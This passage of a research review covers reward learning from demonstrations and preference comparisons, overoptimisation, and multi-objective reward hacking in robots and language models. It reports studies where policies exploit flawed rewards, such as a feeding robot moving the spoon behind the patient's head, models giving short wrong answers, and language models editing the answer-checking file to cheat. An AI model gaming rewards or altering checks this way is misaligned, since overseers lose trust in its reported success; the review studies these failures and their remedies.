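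The next check is whether one set of weights explains all of a single person's trips and answers. If the two conflict, the system has probably misinterpreted one of them. In the route example, the robot could show the demonstrator all three routes and ask for another trip. If they now take A, the list of options caused the conflict. If they still take B, they may have changed their mind, or may dislike something about A that the features leave out.

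If each person is consistent but no single set of weights fits everyone, the people probably disagree. When nobody recorded who answered, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues can still flag a problem. It learns a range of scores for each option instead of one number, and reports what share of the variation the visible features explain. For chatbot answers, this share was 0.89 for judgments of helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness under one version of the method, but 0.53 for a mix of the two. A low share shows that something is missing, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be disagreement, careless answers or differently understood instructions.

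### Who decides between the weights?

Suppose the checks succeed, and the system knows exactly that couriers have a weight of 0.8 and helpers 0.2. If 80% of people are couriers, A has the highest average worth, at 4.08 against 3.68 for B. If the aim is to protect whoever does worst, B is better, because it gives helpers 3.2 instead of 1.2. More data would make the weights more precise, but it would not show which of these rules to use. Both rules also assume that a point for a courier is worth the same as a point for a helper, which people's choices do not establish.

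Halpern (2026) makes the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators inherently disagree, reward modelling goes beyond statistical estimation and becomes a way of aggregating preferences. Hong and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about better models of people, acknowledge that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn.

Theory can still show what each rule would do. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, a designer sets a minimum level of welfare for everyone and then maximises the total, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Using the preferences of 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers, they found that maximising the total, pooled training and the random draw all left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting a minimum prevented this, but the higher the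 minimum, the more it reduced average welfare.

They leave open who should set the floor, which they call a question of governance. Pooled training doesn't avoid that question, because the choice of annotators already determines how much weight each group gets. If a company hires three couriers for every helper, the couriers' preferences get three quarters of the weight.

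## What goes wrong when a policy is trained on the learned rewards?

A policy trained on a learned reward can behave badly even when the reward fits all of its data. Suppose a neural network learns a reward for helping people from recordings of route A (6 packages, nobody helped), route B (4 packages, 3 people helped) and route C (1 package, 5 people helped). In every recording, the robot helps everyone it approaches, so the network ends up counting approaches. It still scores the three routes correctly, at 0, 3 and 5, and predicts every comparison between them. During policy training, the robot starts circling a crowded square, approaching 50 people and helping none of them. With weights of 0.5 each on packages and people, circling scores 25 and route B scores 3.5.

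No test on the recorded trips could have revealed this error. Training a policy exposes it because the algorithm searches for the behaviour that scores highest, even if that high score is a mistake.

### Adversarial rewards and new policies

Most tests of AIRL measure the performance of the policy it trains alongside the reward. MORAL trains a new policy on the reward, which is a harder test. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that this retraining fails from most random starting points, even when AIRL's own policy does well. In their experiments, a simulated car has to reach a goal flag on one of two hills and avoid a decoy on the other. Their charts show only the best of five runs, so they don't show how often retraining failed.

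*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem more directly with a simulated robot arm. The arm had a known reward for its task, such as reaching a point behind a wall, and had to learn a second reward from an expert, such as one for moving at a certain speed. The agent learned the right speed during AIRL, but a new agent trained from scratch on the learned reward did not, even on the same task with the same target. The learned reward's correlation with the true one was only 0.18. Potential shaping can lower this correlation without doing harm, so the new agent's wrong speed is better evidence that the learned reward was faulty.

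A likely cause is that AIRL's discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current policy. Late in training, that policy behaves almost like the expert, so nothing keeps the reward accurate for the clumsy behaviour of a new agent.

More varied demonstrations helped. When the experts pursued five different targets in one task, new agents reached 82% to 93% of the desired speed on new targets, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. When the experts came from six tasks, the learned reward correlated at 0.88 with the true reward on an unseen task. A new agent using the learned reward on that task averaged a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent without the learned reward. For MORAL, this would mean recording the courier and the helper in several districts. But Glazer and colleagues gave their method the true reward for every task, and it had to learn only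 a simple numerical target.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

The robot that counts approaches has learned a spurious feature, one that is correlated with good behaviour in the data but does not make the behaviour good. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how much damage such features can do. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

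| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each bad policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward it was trained on, so the training algorithm did not cause the failure. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one scored 124.

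In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin far faster than anything in the data.

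Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because there the network had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon.

Withholding relevant information from the reward network also caused failures. When the network's inputs left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the contents, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies systems whose state is partly hidden and must be estimated. In its bound on the reward error, the part caused by wrong estimates of the hidden state does not shrink with more comparisons, though the other part does. Zolnouri and Cayci do not train a policy on the learned reward.

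Noisy answers made the policies worse, and ordinary tests did not detect this either. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned and true rewards on the feeding task. On the training data, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but on the behaviour of the trained policies it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

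Annotators can introduce a spurious feature themselves by judging a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. They may prefer a clip that ends with the robot fully loaded at the depot, because deliveries usually follow. If the network rewards loading itself, the robot can collect reward by repeatedly loading and unloading without delivering anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment.

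### Overoptimisation

A policy often improves for a while before it starts to exploit such errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the improvement ends. They used a large reward model instead of people to compare outputs, and trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

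They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})}$ and found that the gain in true reward was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first formula is for generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the learned score continues to rise. The first curve peaks exactly halfway to the point where the gain is entirely lost.

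Random error in the learned reward explains only part of this. If the learned score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, a policy that gains two points of learned score gains on average one point of true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the learned score, but it doesn't fall. The decline requires another kind of error, such as errors that grow as the policy reaches unfamiliar situations, as with the score for circling the square.

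*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (a 2024 follow-up) found that the second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of the available options are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

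$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of options that are relevant in a given situation. The data limit follows from a simple argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M options, and about a share p of those are relevant. The system knows nothing about the rest, so on average they are no better than a random choice. The best of N normally distributed values lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

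More comparisons therefore raise the ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand to a million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The bound also implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

In experiments with M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, peak true reward roughly followed a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the answers were free of errors, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but the exact formula is less certain, because a curve based on log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy answers.

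The theory also assumes that comparing two options reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas a robot's reward network is useful because it generalises. In the theory, the gain from a well-built proxy levels off and never falls, which puts an upper limit on the gain but does not explain the decline. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

### Objectives missing from the vector

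Sometimes every learned reward is accurate but the reward vector omits something people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why optimisation tends to sacrifice whatever is missing.

Suppose a robot divides ten hours a day between deliveries, helping people and steering carefully around vases. The true value of a day is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so each activity has diminishing returns. The reward vector covers only deliveries and helping people.

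| | Deliveries | Help | Care with vases | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 h | 1 h | 8 h | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Best moment | 3.3 h | 3.3 h | 3.3 h | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| End of training | 5 h | 5 h | 0 h | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The learned reward rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because the robot was too cautious, and then falls below where it began.

If the robot spends any time on care, it can raise its reward by spending slightly less and using the time for another delivery. Its reward is therefore highest only when care is at its minimum. This holds for any reward that increases with each listed objective, whatever the weights.

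The argument holds only if the omitted objective competes with the listed ones for a limited resource. If the safest street is also the quickest, the robot gains nothing by endangering the vases. Driving an objective to its minimum is also not always disastrous. In the example, the loss is modest because care cannot go below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two further conditions. The omitted objective must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if the objectives contribute separately to value and cost, each has a minimum marginal cost, and the value gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an objective increases.

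### When one reward takes over the sum

A reward vector gives the policy several rewards to exploit, and a large error in one of them can mislead the policy even if that reward has a low weight. With a weight of 0.2 on people, circling the square scores 0.2 × 50 = 10, while route A, the best real route, scores 4.8.

A reward component can also dominate training even when it contains no errors. Recent experiments on this train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), mostly using handwritten rewards. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm adds up the rewards for each attempt, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages each attempt.

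*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most between attempts has the most influence on training. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the training signal are about 0.2 and 0.98. In the paper's English-to-Japanese translation experiment, one reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, which varied more. One model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one case it wrote easy English instead of Japanese.

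To fix this, they standardise each reward separately before adding them, which raised the accuracy score to 0.66 and readability to 0.69. MORAL's normalisation, which divides by the size of the expert's return, does not equalise variation in this way.

#### The easier reward wins

Even when rewards vary equally, the problem remains if one is much easier to earn. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and brevity. Within five training steps, the model learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which raised the total reward from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

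Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that this can happen from any starting policy in a simple model with an easy reward and a hard one. Suppose a robot can concentrate on either deliveries or helping. Concentrating on deliveries always earns the delivery reward and earns the help reward 10% of the time. Concentrating on helping earns the help reward 91% of the time and the delivery reward 10% of the time. With equal weights, deliveries earn a total of 1.10 on average and helping earns 1.01, so training ends with the robot concentrating on deliveries, even if it began by mostly helping.

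This is a failure only if people care sufficiently more about helping. In the example, helping is the better choice when its weight exceeds about 0.53, so weights learned accurately from comparisons would fix the problem. But if an attempt to help earned the help reward only 19% of the time, the weight would have to exceed 0.91.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the weights. When no attempt in a group succeeds at the hard objective, the attempts' rewards differ only on the easy one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives the easy reward its full influence, whether its weight is 0.5 or 0.01. In one set of experiments, Li and colleagues gave a small model an extra reward for negative answers, which are rarely correct. At every weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, the model ended up giving almost only negative answers, though lower weights delayed this. For a larger model, a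 weight of 0.1 was safe.

They also tested separate standardisation with a reward for brevity. The larger model solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when it was trained on correctness alone. Their own method, which rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, solved 58% with answers 44% shorter. That method requires one objective to take priority over the others, which may not be the case for a robot that has to satisfy both a courier and a helper.

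Yuan and colleagues instead raise the weight of any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. On three mathematics benchmarks, this increased one model's average accuracy from 38% to 61%, but its format score fell from 94 to 70. If the original weights came from people's comparisons, changing those weights during training also partly overrides the preferences people expressed.

### Which remedies work?

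#### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point or from the data. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted like stopping training early, because it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the true reward at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

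Tien and colleagues used a classifier to penalise behaviour unlike the training data, and the policies became worse, apparently because the agent learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well. They did not update the classifier during training, and doing so might give better results.

A penalty for leaving demonstrated behaviour has another drawback when there are several objectives. If the courier always takes A and the helper always takes C, the demonstrations include neither the compromise, B, nor the exploit, circling the square, so the penalty would discourage both.

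#### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward networks trained on the same data. A pessimistic system gives less weight to a high score when the networks' scores differ or, more generally, when the data support it poorly. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour. Li and colleagues summarise earlier experiments as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the networks share systematic errors. For example, if approaching and helping always coincide in the recordings, every network may learn to reward approaches, and all of them will then give circling a high score.

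#### Examples of bad behaviour

Bad examples can teach a network what to avoid, but only if they include the relevant mistakes. The data of Tien and colleagues ranged from expert to random behaviour. In the reaching task, the network still gave its highest score to a folded arm that spun very fast, although it correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. LEOPARD's mixed results with failed demonstrations also suggest that adding failures does not reliably help.

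#### New comparisons during training

The most direct remedy is to ask questions about the current policy's behaviour, since that behaviour shows which mistakes in the reward matter. In the firefighting task of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, such questions made the difference between useless and good policies, though the method used millions of simulated answers. Tien and colleagues had less success in what they describe as a preliminary test. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old data, and updated the reward and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though the reward still predicted comparisons well.

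New answers also have to change the part of the system that is wrong. If an annotator rejects circling the square, MORAL can only lower the weight on the faulty reward for helping. Circling still scores best until the weight on packages exceeds 0.89, and then the robot takes route A and helps nobody. The robot would take route B only if the system corrected the reward function itself.

Even that doesn't fix a missing objective, because someone has to add it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep improving the outcome by regularly updating the list to include the objectives that matter most at the time. This holds only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The guarantee also ends once the most important omitted objective matters as much as those on the list. If the robot may waste resources, the best guarantee comes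 from switching it off immediately.

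## Does the same analysis apply to language models?

Developers also train language models on demonstrations and comparisons, but they use the two kinds of data differently from MORAL. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are good answers to a set of prompts.
2. Reward modelling: annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to score answers with the Bradley-Terry model.
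3. Reinforcement learning: the model trains on these scores, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

MORAL learns reward functions from demonstrations and uses comparisons only to set the weights, whereas RLHF learns the whole reward from comparisons. Demonstrations in RLHF only supply a starting point, much as they did in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues.

Text generation fits the same kind of decision problem. A state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the language model is the policy. Each action adds its token to the text, so the current state and action fully determine the next state.

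### When copying and inferring a reward are the same

Fine-tuning maximises the probability of the demonstrated answers. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does the same, but with the probability written as exp(r(x,y))/Z(x), where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x. If the reward can take any value for any answer, both methods give the same probabilities. Training on the inferred reward with the usual entropy bonus then reproduces the fine-tuned model.

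Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove this token by token. They start from IQ-Learn's formula for the reward. Without discounting, the log-probability of a token is

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

The intermediate values cancel over a whole answer, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt, V(s₀). Since V(s₀) is log Z(x), this difference is exactly the maximum-entropy log-likelihood. The sum over all trajectories needs no extra computation here, because a language model's probabilities already add up to 1. The proof assumes that the method puts no extra penalty on the reward. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes such a penalty, and setting its strength to zero recovers ordinary fine-tuning.

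A fine-tuned model therefore contains a reward, but that reward may not reflect anyone's preferences. If 80% of the demonstrated answers open with "Sure" and 20% with "Certainly", and the continuations are equally good, the implied reward is 1.39 higher for "Sure" than for "Certainly". This is like the courier's left turn, except that the writers probably don't care which word comes first.

### What a separate reward can add

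*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for comparisons. Learning a reward first gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. Learning a reward model first can lose information but cannot add any, yet methods that do so usually perform better in practice.

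They find the best support, partly from experiments on summarisation, for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple reward takes less data to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple reward. The route example shows the same advantage. A robot that copies someone's trips in one district has nothing to copy in a district with different routes, but weights on packages and people apply in both.

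Another argument is that errors compound when a learner copies demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a result that the bound on such a learner's loss grows with the square of the task's length. The usual reasoning is that practice teaches a learner to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this carries over to text, because an ordinary language model can't delete a word it has written. The reasoning seems more relevant to models that work through a problem before answering, since they can reject a first attempt and try again.

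### Rewards from demonstrations alone

Sun and van der Schaar made an early attempt in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, then used its score to pick the best of several answers, as Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal explain in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). Using the fine-tuned model's answers instead of the demonstrations reduced the risk that the classifier would just detect who had written the text. Sun and van der Schaar left alternating between reward and policy updates, as AIRL does, to later work. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) also learns a reward model without comparisons, and reports that its method compares well with other demonstration-only methods.

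Li, Vu and colleagues extract a reward from the fine-tuned model. They take the log-probability it gives each token and subtract the log-probability given by a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. Without the subtraction, the reward favours short answers, because each extra token adds a log-probability, which is zero or negative. They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations and then trained them further on this reward. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the further-trained models to the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the benchmark. Without the subtraction, the figure was 40% to 51%.

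This reward is positive for whatever became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, so the extra training pushes the model further in the same direction. That can evidently help, but it adds no information about what people want beyond what the demonstrations contain.

Copying has a bigger disadvantage when demonstrations contain only final answers and the model has to reason its way to them. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is as hard to compute as Z was for the robot. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum with an adversarial method called RARO, in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and gives an answer. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The policy gets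 a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

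The figures for puzzles and mathematics show accuracy, and those for poems show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. On mathematics, fine-tuning did slightly worse than no training (44.2%). RARO recovered most of the benefit of an automatic checker on the puzzles and somewhat more than half on mathematics.

Giving the critic two answers to compare addresses a weakness of GAIL. Once the policy matches the expert, GAIL's discriminator can do no better than chance, and a critic with the same weakness adds noise to the reward. In mathematics tests with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic was given single answers, and to 38.6% when it could not return a tie.

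### Training on both kinds of data

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fits one reward to both demonstrations and preference comparisons. Its method, AIHF, maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the comparisons plus a coefficient times the likelihood of the demonstrations under the best policy for the current reward. Like AIRL, AIHF alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy.

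They also show that in ordinary RLHF, if fine-tuning implies one reward and the comparisons give another, the final policy follows the sum of the two, regardless of how much data each is based on.

For example, suppose route C is closed and the demonstrations are 1,000 trips by someone who takes A 38% of the time and B otherwise. There are only four comparisons of A with B, and by chance A wins three. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations reproduces the 38% rate. The reward model then scores A above B by log 3, or 1.10, and reinforcement learning with a penalty strength of 1 adds this to the log-odds of A, so the robot takes A 65% of the time. A joint fit that weights all 1,004 choices equally keeps A at about 38%. A designer who distrusts the comparisons could also raise the penalty in RLHF, which shrinks the reward before adding it, but would have to know by how much.

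In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, AIHF's answers scored an average of 1.17 on a separate reward model, against 0.71 for RLHF's. With 10,000 comparisons the gap narrowed, with scores of 1.19 and 0.90. The demonstrations were the preferred answers from part of the same comparison dataset, so the test did not use two independent groups of people.

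A 7-billion-parameter model trained with AIHF averaged 64.8% on six standard benchmarks. The best existing method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), averaged 63.2%. DPO fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. AIHF's reward model was better than an ordinary one at judging reasoning (76.8% against 69.2%) but about the same or slightly worse at judging chat and safety. Joint training therefore seems most useful when one kind of data is scarce.

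### Learning from correct answers

A question may have thousands of correct answers, and copying a demonstrator means learning how often they give each one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unnecessary if one good answer is enough. Standard theory assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small set of possible policies. The paper instead assumes that the rule for what counts as a good answer belongs to a small set of possible rewards, and lets the demonstrator choose among good answers in any way.

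With ten questions and three correct answers to each, a single reward is consistent with 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, demonstrators who choose evenly among some or all of the correct answers. A learner that copies the demonstrator has to tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues prove that likelihood maximisation can fail under their assumption, and they give a different algorithm that succeeds. To come within ε of a flawless demonstrator's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, it needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(N)/ε, where N is the number of possible rewards.

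If the only unknown is a weight with 100 possible values and ε is 0.01, the bound is about 460 demonstrations, ignoring constants. For an imperfect demonstrator, the bound divides by ε² instead of ε, which gives about 46,000. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that this dependence on ε is unavoidable in general when the system gives one answer. For example, if the demonstrator picks the better of two answers only 52% of the time, identifying the better one takes thousands of examples. A system that may give two answers can offer both, and they prove that a 1/ε dependence is then enough for any demonstrator. Their measure counts only the best answer offered, so someone still has to recognise it.

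A stricter goal is for one policy to do as well as the demonstrator under every possible reward at once. This suits multi-objective problems. If half the trips follow route A and half route C, a policy that copies the demonstrator reproduces that mixture, although route B does better than the mixture on both objectives. Under the stricter goal, the robot may take B every time, without first working out the courier's or the helper's reward. But the robot is only guaranteed to do as well as the mixture, and only if the set of possible rewards contains the ones that matter.

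### How training combines several objectives

Developers want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and the simplest approach is to score each quality separately and average the scores. Wiliński and colleagues compared this with weights inferred from demonstrations. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is the log of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. There are separate classifiers for adults and children, because a good answer for one may be bad for the other.

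They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 demonstrations and had another language model compare its answers with those of the untrained version.

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the equal-weight average | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Maximising the equal-weight average of helpfulness and harmlessness made the fine-tuned model worse, while PARED improved it for both audiences. On a second model, Gemma, the equal-weight average did better, with a win rate of 75.9% compared with 61.8% for PARED, so inferred weights are not reliably better than a simple guess. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, so the test is also weak evidence of how PARED would handle human mistakes.

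PARED's named features made it easy to trace one failure to answer length. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating the classifier, it kept rewarding length. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the share of comparisons won fell to 58.1%. Updating the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with 83.7% of comparisons won using the fixed classifier and 84.6% using the updated one.

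#### Multiplying instead of adding

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) combines an automatic check of correctness with a classifier that judges whether an answer looks like a demonstration. Its method, VARL, multiplies the two scores. Suppose a cheating answer passes the check but looks nothing like a demonstration, so it scores 1 and 0, while an honest but wrong answer scores 0 and 0.5. Adding the scores would give the cheating answer a reward of 1 and the honest one 0.5, so a model that can't yet solve the task would do better by cheating. Multiplying them gives both answers 0, and only a correct answer that resembles a demonstration gets any reward.

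The language-model experiment used number puzzles in which the model could edit the file that checked its answer. Models trained only to pass this check almost always cheated, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model it trained cheated about 1% of the time, although 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Adding the scores worked much less well on these puzzles, but made little difference when the task was to fix bugs in programs.

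Multiplying rewards requires a meaningful zero, and comparisons don't determine where zero is. Multiplying packages by people gives routes A, B and C scores of 0, 12 and 5. If the learned package reward were 100 points higher on every route, the products would be 0, 312 and 505, and C would replace B as the best route. VARL avoids this problem because a pass mark and a probability both have fixed zeros.

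#### Rubrics and model judges

For tasks without an automatic check, a language model can grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Cai and colleagues cite work by Gunjal and colleagues in which a strong model writes the rubric beforehand. The objectives are explicit in a rubric, as they are in the route table, but somebody still has to decide how much each criterion counts. Damani and colleagues object that rubric grades, like other grades from a model, reduce quality to a single number.

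Their story-writing experiment shows what such a number can leave out, although its judge compared stories without a rubric. Training on the judge's verdicts alone gave the highest win rate against human stories, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. VARL won almost as often and stayed much closer to the mix of tones in human stories.

### Which assumptions carry over?

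Known dynamics remove several earlier problems. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so there is no ambiguity about how reward is split between lucky and unlucky outcomes. Annotators usually compare complete answers to the same prompt, so differences in where clips end also stop being a problem if shaping potentials are zero at the end. With a known β and enough data, either demonstrations or comparisons determine the reward for every complete answer up to one constant per prompt, but neither determines how that reward is divided among the tokens.

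This holds only while the model writes all the text. When it searches the web, runs a program or waits for a user's reply, it doesn't control what comes next, and the earlier difficulties return.

The assumptions about β also apply fully to language models. Fine-tuning treats each demonstration as a choice among all possible texts, although no writer considers more than a few. Reward modelling normally fits one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers. Swamy and colleagues call this unreasonable for data pooled across annotators, though they use the model for most of their own analysis. In AIHF, someone has to choose the coefficient that sets the weight of demonstrations relative to comparisons.

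Linear weights are less restrictive within a single answer. The final state contains the whole text, so a reward for the finished answer can include a product of scores or a minimum level of harmlessness. The shop that wants at least 2 packages on every trip could state its rule this way. A fixed reward still can't express a goal about many answers together, such as variety. If an ominous story scores highest, the best policy writes one every time. VARL avoids this by retraining its classifier, which gives ominous stories lower scores once the model writes too many.

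The assumption that annotators share one set of values is as doubtful for language models as it was for the robot. PARED relaxes it by learning a reward for each audience, but this requires knowing which audience is asking, and it assumes that all adults want the same thing.
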